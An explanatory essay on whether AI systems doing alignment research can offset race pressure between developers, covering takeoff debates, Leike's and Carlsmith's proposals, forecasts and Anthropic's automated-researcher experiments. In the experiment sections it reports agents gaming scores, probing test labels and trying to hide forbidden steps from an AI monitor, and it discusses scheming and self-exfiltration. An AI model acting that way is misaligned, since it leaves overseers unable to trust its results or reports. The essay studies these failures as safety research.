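# AI-Assisted Alignment as an Answer to Race Pressure

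## What is the hope that AI systems will do alignment research, and what is the objection?

AI-assisted alignment is the use of AI systems to do the research that would make later, more capable AI systems safe. Alignment here means making an AI system pursue the goals and follow the limits its developers intend, while capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. A developer can succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, its newest model may write excellent software while its staff remain unsure what the model would do if nobody checked the software.

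Most current alignment methods depend on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward answers like those they rated highly. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the announcement of a new research team, said that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so these methods will not carry over to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. New methods are needed, but there are few researchers to develop them. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) gives an estimate of about 100 people working full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and six times as many by 2025. Most resources in AI still went to making it faster, smarter and cheaper.

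The hope is that AI systems will supply the labor that alignment research lacks. The objection is that the companies running those systems compete with one another, so they may use that labor to improve capabilities instead, or decline to pay for the safety methods it produces.

### Why a gradual takeoff seems safer

Takeoff is the passage from human-level to superhuman AI, and much of the argument about catastrophe depends on how fast it happens. In a fast takeoff, an AI system becomes good at AI research and improves itself, which makes it even better at AI research. The cycle repeats until one system exceeds all of humanity in every mental ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity gets only one try at aligning such a system. They expect that try to fail because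 engineers rarely solve a hard problem without learning from failures.

*More Was Possible*, Collier's 2025 review of the book, answers that the conclusion depends on a sharp break between present systems and the dangerous one. If progress is continuous, even if it is fast, developers have "more than one shot at the goal". They can study each generation of systems and correct its faults in the next. Collier points out that progress has followed fairly predictable scaling laws, which relate the resources used in training to the resulting performance. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent a good while there. She also cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an example of a problem that was corrected. In 2023 the chatbot, in a persona called Sydney, raged at a journalist whose marriage it had tried to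 break up. Such open hostility has since become very rare in chatbots.

Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments do not need a fast takeoff, and his view has some support. Developers can learn from a weak system that misbehaves without doing lasting harm, but this does not give them a second try with a system strong enough to take control. How useful the practice is depends on how closely the last harmless system resembles the first dangerous one, which nobody knows in advance. Collier accepts that techniques that worked on a small 2023 model may fail on more capable and autonomous successors. Her argument counts against the book's claim that disaster is certain, but it does not establish how likely disaster is.

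A "gradual" takeoff here means one that passes through usable intermediate systems, though it may do so within months.

Correcting a flaw takes time, and a developer that stops to do it can lose its lead. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and discovers a flaw that would take five months to repair. If it stops to make the repair and the rival carries on, it finishes two months behind. Race pressure is the competitive position a developer expects to lose by slowing down while its rivals do not. A gradual takeoff may increase this pressure because intermediate systems are useful and earn money, which gives more companies a reason to compete and gives those already competing more to lose by pausing. The forum post *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?* says that in a slow takeoff with many competing developers, alignment may be easier and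 less likely to be the thing that fails, but the leading companies have a growing economic incentive to ignore safety. It presents a race to the bottom as the main worry in such a world, which would mean that developers had chances to correct mistakes but did not take them.

### How the proposal developed

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, described the best-known version of this hope in 2022. He suggested that researchers stop trying to solve the whole alignment problem themselves and build an "alignment MVP". MVP stands for minimal viable product, the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. Leike's MVP would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because a machine can work faster than they do and try many ideas in parallel.

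The plan relies on people being able to recognize good work that they could not have produced. Leike defended this assumption in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, arguing that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. He said the approach was "pretty likely going to work". He had also recognized the main difficulty from the start, which is that a system good at alignment research would be similar to one that speeds up AI progress in general, because the daily work of the two fields is much the same. In 2022 he replied that machine learning research would probably become automated anyway, so an alignment MVP would not change the overall pace.

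In July 2023 the proposal became company policy. OpenAI announced a team under Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, with a promise of computing power and a four-year deadline. Its goal was a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which the company would then run at very large scale to align superintelligence step by step. Aligning the first such researcher called for three pieces of work:

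- a training method that still functions where people struggle to judge the answers, with AI systems helping to evaluate other AI systems;
- validation of the resulting model, through automated searches for bad behavior and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings;
- a test of the whole procedure, in which researchers train misaligned models on purpose and see whether their methods catch them.

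The host of episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (2023), who interviewed Leike that month, summarized the plan as building a trustworthy human-level AI alignment researcher, then using it to solve the rest of the problem.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, examined the idea in detail in a series of essays. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sets a stricter standard for an alignment MVP than Leike did: the system must safely perform all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Carlsmith then compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence, one using human labor alone and one that first builds an alignment MVP. An alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP and then have its help. The second route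 may also work when the first doesn't, because people might be able to build the MVP but not the superintelligence on their own.

That comparison is about what is possible in principle. Carlsmith considers automating alignment research urgent because of two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, access to increasingly capable AI systems drives further progress in capabilities. In the safety loop, safe access to such systems improves people's ability to handle still more capable ones. He most fears that fast, plentiful AI labor will drive the capabilities loop while safety work depends on "slow, scarce humans". In that case, the humans run out of time unless the safety problem turns out to need little work or developers hold capabilities back a great deal. Automating alignment research is a way to apply AI labor to safety as well.

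Carlsmith thinks people can keep supervising and checking an alignment MVP's output, stepping in when they find a problem. He thinks there is "a real shot" at success, though he doesn't treat it as the expected result, and he names three broad ways to fail. People may fail to evaluate the research. The AI systems may be scheming, that is, hiding their real aims in order to pursue them later, and may sabotage or withhold good work. Or developers may not supply the time, data, computing power and staff. He writes that he has no fancy response to this last danger, and that somebody has to make the investment and create the time. He therefore still sees a role for capability restraint, the choice to delay or limit capabilities that one could build now. A later essay by Carlsmith treats capability restraint as one of three "security factors", along with safety progress and risk evaluation.

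In 2023, OpenAI's target was an automated alignment researcher. In September 2026, it said it was making strong progress toward a broader goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. A general AI researcher can work on alignment or on capabilities, and its owner decides which. Fortune (2026) reported both the hope that such systems will produce a breakthrough in alignment and many safety experts' fear of them.

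### What has to be true

For AI labor to make a competitive, gradual takeoff safe, six things have to hold, at least roughly:

1. There is a window: a period after AI systems become useful for alignment research and before systems arrive that are too capable to use safely without its results.
2. AI systems can do the alignment research that matters, including the parts that have no clear test of success.
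3. People can tell whether the research is right.
4. Developers give enough labor and computing power to it.
5. The resulting methods are cheap enough to use in a race. The cost of a method in money, delay or lost performance is its alignment tax.
6. Rivals adopt the methods, or the leading developer can afford to slow down and does.

These conditions can partly stand in for one another. A long window can make up for a small research effort, and developers can adopt a method without pausing if it places no burden on them. A complete failure of one condition is harder to make up for. For example, even excellent research protects no one if no developer uses it.

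A technical objection concerns the second and third conditions, that AI systems can do the research and that people can check it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that the plan could go badly wrong even if the AI systems are not scheming. Alignment research involves many fuzzy tasks, whose results people must evaluate using judgments that others could dispute. Errors in those tasks could add up to a persuasive but false safety assessment, which could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system. The post *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* adds that researchers can usually test a claimed gain in capabilities by running the system and measuring it, but they cannot test a method for aligning superintelligence by deploying a misaligned one and adjusting after the catastrophe.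 Carlsmith would start with the alignment research that experiments or formal proofs can check, and use a great deal of it to improve ways of checking the rest.

The race objection concerns the last three conditions: how much labor goes to safety, what the methods cost, and whether they spread. A critic can grant that AI systems do superb alignment research and that people can verify all of it, and still object that somebody has to assign them the work, pay for the results and wait for them.

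In practice the two objections reinforce each other. If progress in capabilities shows up as a rising score and progress in alignment as a disputed argument, a manager under pressure gets more visible results by using AI labor on capabilities. The boundary between the two fields is also unclear. The post *What just happened?* contends that alignment researchers did much to advance AI capabilities over the past decade, and that the distinction between the two kinds of research has lost most of its meaning. This is one critic's contentious history of the field, but it gives a reason not to take a company's own count of "safety" work at face value.

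### The race objection in full

A small model shows why more AI labor might not help. Suppose a developer must do an amount of research C to reach a dangerous level of capability, and an amount S to make that level safe. It gives a fraction f of its research labor to safety and the rest to capabilities. AI assistance multiplies the output of each hour by a in safety and by b in capabilities. The safety work finishes first, or at the same moment, only if

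f × a / ((1 − f) × b) ≥ S / C.

The total quantity of labor has dropped out. Doubling it brings the safety results and the dangerous system forward together.

In an invented example, safety takes a quarter as much work as capabilities, so without AI assistance the developer has to give safety at least 20 percent of its labor. If AI then makes capabilities research ten times as productive while safety research stays human, the requirement rises to about 71 percent, which is the case Carlsmith fears. Automating alignment research as well, so that AI speeds up both tenfold, returns the requirement to 20 percent. But a developer that was giving safety only 5 percent would still be giving it too little. For 5 percent to be enough, AI would have to speed up safety research nearly five times as much as capabilities research.

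The model is crude, since it treats both bodies of work as fixed in advance and ignores computing power and experiments that take months no matter how many researchers work on them. But it shows that the dispute is about f, the fraction of labor spent on alignment, and the pressure on it. If a developer raises f from 5 percent to 20 percent, its labor on capabilities falls by about a sixth, and a goal twelve months away is delayed by a little over two months. A developer with a six-month lead over its nearest rival would stay ahead, but one with a one-month lead would not, and it may reasonably fear that a less careful company will arrive first. Every developer can reason this way at once, even if none of them wants a catastrophe.

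The inequality also has to hold for every company that reaches the dangerous level, unless one company's safety results carry over to the others. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to share its results broadly and saw the safety of other companies' models as part of its work. Sharing a method saves rivals from having to discover it, but to use it they still have to accept slower training, weaker performance or a later release.

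Showing that AI systems can do good alignment research would therefore not be enough to answer the race objection. An answer also needs evidence that competing developers put enough of their AI labor into safety, or that AI helps safety research far more than capabilities research. It must also show that the resulting methods take little extra time or money, or improve products, and that competitors adopt them. What companies have done, especially if they paused at a loss to themselves, is better evidence than what they say they will do. AI labor need not remove every disadvantage of caution. If it can shorten the necessary delay from years to a few months, a developer with a lead of that length could accept the delay and stay ahead.

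## Does a gradual takeoff leave time for AI systems to do alignment research?

A gradual takeoff may leave time for alignment research between the first useful AI systems and the first dangerous ones. How much research gets done depends on more than the length of this period, because AI labor can also speed up the development of dangerous systems.

### The sweet spot

Carlsmith calls the stage at which this research could happen the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". AI systems at this stage could radically improve safety if developers can get them to apply their abilities to it, but they could not disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Because the definition depends on a system's abilities and not its aims, a system with bad aims may still fall within the sweet spot.

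Developers can widen the sweet spot by taking better precautions, because its definition takes precautions into account. For example, a model that could copy itself out of a poorly secured data center may be unable to leave a well-secured one. AI systems could do some of this defensive work by finding security flaws or watching for AI systems that operate without permission. The sweet spot may also begin at different levels of capability for different tasks. Helping rivals negotiate an agreement, for instance, may take less capability than doing alignment research.

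The strategy is therefore to reach the sweet spot, stay there as long as possible, and use the time for a great deal of AI-driven safety work. Staying there may require capability restraint. If developers can delay for only a limited time, Carlsmith sees a case for delaying inside the sweet spot, when both AI systems and humans can work on safety. If they wait until after the sweet spot, they have to do the same research with systems that are in a position to take over.

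Carlsmith also gives reasons to distrust this plan. The sweet spot is more dangerous than any earlier stage, because the systems in it may be unable to take over only because of the precautions around them. They could probably also advance capabilities quickly if someone assigned them to it. Companies and governments that practice slowing down early may find it easier later, while a plan to race until the last moment and then slow down gives people good reason to doubt that anyone will slow down. He is also unsure whether there will be a usable sweet spot, especially a long one.

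Some researchers reject the idea more completely. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think, roughly, that AI labor will stay unhelpful or unsafe until humans make radical progress on alignment, and that humans may need to enhance their own abilities to make that progress. If they are right, only a long pause would provide enough time for alignment research, because intermediate systems could not safely help with it.

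### How the safety tax changes as AI improves

The safety tax (also called the alignment tax) may vary with the level of capability. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt expects it to start low, rise to a peak, and then fall.

The risk starts low because a system about as smart as a person has few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. Such a system would struggle to build a power base. To become an independent leading AI laboratory, it would need enormous computing power and something like a large organization working in secret. It could try to steer an AI company from within, but staff who know of this danger can look for signs of it.

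Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be low again once AI is far beyond human ability. By then, human and AI researchers will probably have worked out much of the theory and practice of aligning systems smarter than themselves. They may know how to build minds that reason safely by design and need little oversight. People will also understand the danger better, which should make it easier to agree to devote resources to safety.

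The peak therefore falls in between, when AI is mildly or moderately superhuman. Cotton-Barratt thinks this is also when automated capabilities research is most likely to be far ahead of automated safety research. Before this period, people automate research at human speed, so no field can get very far ahead. After it, AI systems can probably automate any field, and progress depends more on how developers allocate computing power. During it, AI may do some kinds of research at a superhuman level and others poorly, even if nobody chose that.

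He recognizes that unevenness alone could favor either alignment or capabilities research, but he thinks capabilities research has an early advantage because its progress is easier to measure. Good alignment research may also require philosophical competence, the ability to reason well about questions that nobody can yet test. He expects both of these disadvantages for alignment research to shrink as systems approach strong superintelligence, although he is not very confident in the overall picture. A commenter on his argument gave only a 30 to 40 percent chance that superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default, even if it were trying to do what people wanted. If the commenter is right, the tax may stay high for longer.

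In Cotton-Barratt's account, safety takes the most effort for systems more capable than those that are easiest to use safely. Research done with the earlier systems would therefore have to produce methods that still work on the more capable ones.

### How much alignment research fits in the window

A short calculation shows why a gradual takeoff might still leave too little time. Suppose human researchers without AI help would need T months of capabilities research to get from the first useful systems to the first dangerous ones. If AI makes capabilities research g_c times as fast, the window lasts T / g_c calendar months. If alignment research meanwhile runs at g_s times its human pace, the window holds

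T × g_s / g_c

months of human-pace alignment research.

For example, if T is 12 months and g_c is 4, the window lasts three calendar months. Alignment research at twice the human pace would fit six months of work into that window. At four times the human pace it would fit 12 months of work, and at eight times, 24.

A larger T allows more alignment work, but an unfavorable ratio of alignment speedup to capabilities speedup can cancel that gain. If the gap between useful and dangerous systems would take humans 36 months to cross, and AI speeds up capabilities twelvefold and alignment twofold, the window again lasts three calendar months, enough for six months' worth of alignment work at the human pace. That is no more than in the first case above, although the gap is three times as large.

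The formula also quantifies Carlsmith's case for saving restraint until AI systems are useful. If a developer pauses capabilities research for two months while alignment research runs at four times its human pace, it gains eight months of work, compared with two months if it pauses before AI can help.

The speeds of capabilities and alignment research will probably change during the window. Suppose the gap would take 12 months to cross without AI help. In the first half, AI speeds up both kinds of research fourfold, so that half takes six weeks and yields six months of alignment work. In the second half, AI speeds up capabilities twentyfold but alignment only fivefold, so that half takes about nine days and yields a month and a half of alignment work. The second half is the middle period that worries Cotton-Barratt, and most of the useful work has to happen before it.

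Some work does not speed up. If AI makes both kinds of research eight times as fast instead of four, the window in the first example still allows 12 months' worth of alignment work, but people have only six weeks to read the results and decide whether to believe them. An experiment that takes two months to run would not finish in time.

### Which kind of research AI speeds up first

The usual argument that capabilities will come first is that capabilities research gets clearer feedback. An AI agent can try a thousand changes to a training program and keep the few that raise a test score, but alignment researchers often have no such score.

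The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* contains an attempt to compare the fields in more detail. Its author asked in which order different areas of AI research would become ten times as fast as today. He chose five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research, then rated each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with 10 meaning that the factor makes the area easiest to speed up. Each rating combined his own judgment with those of three AI models, in a ratio of five to three. Averaging his ratings within each group gives the following:

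| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 |
| Routine engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 |
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 |
| Progress limited by labor rather than computing power | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 |
| Company incentive to automate | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 |
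| **Weighted average** | | **5.21** | **6.45** |

The author concluded that most areas of capabilities research would speed up first. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, was the easiest to speed up, at 7.35. Alignment theory came last, at 4.04, because it depends on insight and its progress is hard to verify. But improving the algorithms for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, scored 5.37, below three of the five safety areas, because it depends heavily on computing power.

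The clear-feedback factor accounts for almost the whole result. Without it, the averages are 5.94 for safety and 6.02 for capabilities. Removing the risk of scheming, by contrast, leaves a gap of nearly a point. The model is therefore mostly the feedback argument in numerical form, and anyone who doubts that argument has little reason to accept the forecast.

The author spent about a week on the model and asked readers to take its conclusions lightly. He was unsure of both the weights and the ratings, and he left out human bottlenecks, partial automation and the movement of researchers between fields. He also acknowledged that a large advance in AI might speed up every area at nearly the same time, which would make their order matter less. The scores measure how suitable a field is for automation, so their ratio, 5.21/6.45, is not an estimate of g_s / g_c.

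One commenter challenged the assumption that capabilities research will keep getting clear feedback. Developers give a model tasks to judge whether a change has made it more capable. Once models can do most week-long tasks, testing for further improvement requires even longer tasks, so each test takes longer. Researchers then need a faster test or a reliable substitute. The commenter made exceptions for pre-training, where researchers can measure how well a model predicts text, and for efficiency, where they can hold capability constant and measure cost. Unlike these long capability tests, many safety tests are short. Safety researchers could never run the obvious long one, which is to give a system enough power to take over and see whether it does.

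This reply is plausible for systems well beyond today's, but it does not show that short safety tests are informative. A ten-minute test may be easy to automate and still reveal little about what a system would do if it had real power.

Another reply was that thousands of mediocre examples of an AI system inserting a hidden flaw into software can help researchers who study how to catch such behavior, while thousands of mediocre ideas for improving pre-training may be worth very little. The author agreed that this would favor some safety fields, but he did not change his conclusion. His preferred remedy was for safety researchers to start building their own automation tools now. He also suggested giving them access to a new model a month before capabilities researchers, which would raise g_s without changing g_c.

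Alignment research may have its best chance to go first because it depends less on computing power. If progress in capabilities comes mainly from larger training runs, extra AI researchers cannot speed it up much, whereas many safety fields are limited more by labor than by computing power. In the forum post's model, though, the weight on this factor would have to more than double, from 2.5 to about 5.4, for the two averages to be equal.

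### How long the passage may take

Published forecasts of the takeoff became much shorter during 2026. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, tracks a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) modeled the time from there to superintelligence, defined as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Isshiki (2026), in *Will AGI Come in 2031 and ASI in 2034?*, a Japanese article on the model, gave the model's representative dates as May 2031 and July 2034, a little over three years apart.

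By the spring, the group's Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). A larger change came in November. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes the group's new forecast that an AI system able to take over AI research will likely arrive in 2027. Its forecasters gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down much. These milestones differ from those in the earlier model, so the intervals are not directly comparable, but the new forecast leaves a substantial chance that AI will go from automating research to outperforming top experts in less than a year.

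The largest influence on the November update was a report on research inside Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty.

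If that share is right, AI raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate, and a gap that once took 12 months to cross would now take about seven. This is only a rough estimate of g_c, partly because researchers already had some AI help in the earlier period. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate real progress. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders must rely on METR's judgment.

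Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains, estimating in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence and noted that speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. Likewise, if AI lets an alignment researcher write code ten times as fast, g_s may still be much lower than 10.

Full automation could raise g_c much further. In September 2026, 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, examined this possibility in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which defines an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress happening within months or less. AI systems that do research can be run as many copies, so automation could add the equivalent of millions of people to a field that now has thousands. Progress would then keep accelerating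 if the returns to research effort are above 1, meaning that each improvement in these systems more than makes up for the growing difficulty of further progress.

In *"AI Godfather" Hinton's First RSI Paper*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Dong Jing (2026) reports that the paper's central estimates of those returns are about 1.2 to 1.9, based on past data from three areas of AI research. If AI research were fully automated and similar returns continued, progress could become ten times as fast in about a year and a half. A year of today's progress would then take about five weeks. If T is 12 months and alignment research moves at only twice its human pace, those five weeks would allow less than two and a half months of alignment work.

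That projection is conditional. *Researchers Call for State Oversight Before a Possible "Intelligence Explosion"* (InfoCom, 2026) reports that the paper acknowledges that shortages of computing hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion. Mowshowitz, who agrees with the direction of the November update, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. Naam (2026) goes further, arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI Are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI systems handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. From June to October, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly than the original AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations from METR's benchmark would predict.

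Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt the shortest forecasts. It is less reassuring about the ratio, because alignment research also involves a lot of messy work without a clear test of success. If this slows both kinds of research equally, people get more calendar time to check results, but the same amount of alignment research gets done in the window.

There is much less evidence about g_s. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data, mostly capability benchmarks, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. METR could estimate Anthropic's acceleration because the company had years of benchmark scores to compare. A similar estimate for alignment would need a measure of progress on questions whose answers researchers still dispute.

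## What alignment research have AI systems done so far?

On some alignment problems, AI agents have already produced better results than the human researchers who worked on them. In the clearest cases, people had first supplied a score for the agents to raise. Much of alignment research has no such score, so what these results show depends on the kind of work the agents did. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides it as follows:

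- Empirical alignment research is the design and running of experiments once somebody has settled what to aim for. An example is finding out which of several training methods makes a model deceive users least.
- Conceptual alignment research is theoretical work, or work that rests on judgment, about what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it. An example is deciding what would distinguish an honest model from one that is good at passing honesty tests.
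- Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by checking its training data or supervising it during training.

Cotton-Barratt compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering, and one project can include both. He counts benchmark design as conceptual work, though researchers usually do it alongside their experiments. They often find it the hardest part. An agent can try hundreds of training methods against a benchmark without knowing whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

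### Experiments with a score to raise

Anthropic published its first large test in April 2026. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which imitates the position of people who have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A weak model plays the part of the humans and labels a set of examples, making many mistakes. A stronger model then trains on those labels, and the researcher looks for a way of training it that makes it better than its teacher. The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered":

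(trained model's score − weak teacher's score) / (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

The best possible score is the score the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the best possible score is 80 percent, and the trained model scores 75 percent, then the trained model has recovered 0.75 of the gap between the teacher's score and the best possible one.

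In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. The agents shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a server, which returned a score. The researchers didn't prescribe a workflow, because fixed steps had made the agents do worse in earlier trials.

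Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 of it in five days, working a combined 800 hours. The experiment cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents' methods did less well on other tasks and models. According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on math problems and 0.47 on coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 on math but made coding performance worse. When the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems, the model improved by half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues think a better implementation might have worked, but they also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models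 and data they were developed on.

The 0.97 figure is probably also too high, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and keep whichever version scored best on the test. Some agents worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. In the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to assess, so they did not need the weak teacher. The researchers disqualified the entries in which they caught cheating, but they had not predicted these tricks. Anthropic said that it had chosen a problem unusually well suited to automation and that the result did not make its models general-purpose alignment scientists.

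A second Anthropic experiment, published in August 2026, was closer to the ordinary work of making models safer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on ten kinds of bad behavior that researchers can already measure with benchmarks. For each one they chose a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve. Five agents then worked on it in parallel, in this loop:

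1. Before the loop begins, four other agents survey the research literature and write a shared guide to existing methods.
2. Each research agent reads the guide, a briefing on the failure and the results so far, then chooses a method.
3. It writes a short paper describing the method before there are any results. The system freezes this text so that the agent can't rewrite its reasoning to fit the outcome.
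4. AI monitors read the code. They reject a method if it uses benchmark data, copies answers from a stronger model or differs from its written description.
5. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a type of data-center chip.
6. A separate program tests the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks. It disqualifies the method if the model has clearly become worse at math, general knowledge or following instructions.
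7. The result and code go to a shared forum and leaderboard, and the agent starts another attempt.

This continues for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop improving.

A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. The program combines these shares with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven progress. For example, a method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third gets 40 percent, although the ordinary average is 57 percent. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets a total of zero, whatever its other scores.

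The first version of the paper had the title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. It includes the best result for each failure:

| Failure | What the model does | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---:|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a substitute for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
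| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that comes in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
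| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The revised paper removes "reliably" from the title, limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, and changes "preserving general capability" to "largely preserving" it. The trained models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them. These drops did not disqualify the methods because the tests were too small to reliably detect losses of less than about 11 to 13 points.

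To see whether the improvements were specific to the benchmarks the agents knew about, the researchers hid one benchmark for each failure from them. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. Some of the hidden benchmarks were quite different from the known ones. The one for prompt injection, for example, tested a model using software tools.

The researchers also used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and holds a conversation with the model under test. The agents' methods reduced the bad behavior for almost every failure in conversations of one, three and five turns. The methods also helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though these were still small, with at most 14 billion parameters. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten failures together in models of 32 and 72 billion parameters.

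These gains depended on the benchmarks people chose. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its winning method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2 percent of the gap on a second benchmark for the same failure and made the model worse on a third. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark had the same problem. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, the agents' empirical research succeeded because people had already done some of the conceptual work.

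Higher scores also did not always mean safer models. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from several points on the leaderboard. On Petri's deception scale, where 10 is the worst, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-leaderboard method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, nearly all the improvement likewise came by the middle of the leaderboard. Four methods per failure are too few to explain this, but the results suggest that searching longer for higher scores may add little safety.

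After the runs, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent, for cheating. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In others, the agent built training data that imitated the benchmark, or tried to hide a forbidden step from the AI reviewer. The researchers excluded every flagged attempt. The true rate may be higher, since the monitor may have missed some cases. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection; agents that did try could be harder to catch.

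### Why the comparison with human researchers is uneven

Anthropic announced that its automated researchers had closed 85 percent of the safety gap on deception, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. The human figure comes from 28 people, each with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and an earlier paper on one of the ten failures studied. They proposed 30 methods for seven of those failures, and the automated researchers' best method for each of the seven did better than theirs.

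But the people and the agents did different tasks. Each person had up to eight hours to write down an idea, which the research team then implemented. Unlike the agents, the people could not repeatedly test their ideas and fix what failed. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts for each failure, so some of their advantage is luck, because the highest of 150 noisy scores is usually higher than the method's true performance. Chen and colleagues also include a chart for deception that compares the average of the agents' best methods with the average human idea, which favors the agents further.

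The paper presents this as support for a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. It doesn't treat this as a direct comparison.

The low cost of the search is easier to establish. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The $4 excludes the cost of the chips used for training, so it can't be compared directly with the $22 per agent-hour in the weak-to-strong experiment, which included computing. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours.

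Chen and colleagues also tested whether starting from a human idea helped the agents. They compared 30 runs that began from a researcher's proposal with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found no clear difference. They concluded that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That conclusion seems too broad, because people had still defined the failures and selected the benchmarks, and every run began with a review of human research. The experiment shows only that the agents did not benefit from a suggestion about which method to try first.

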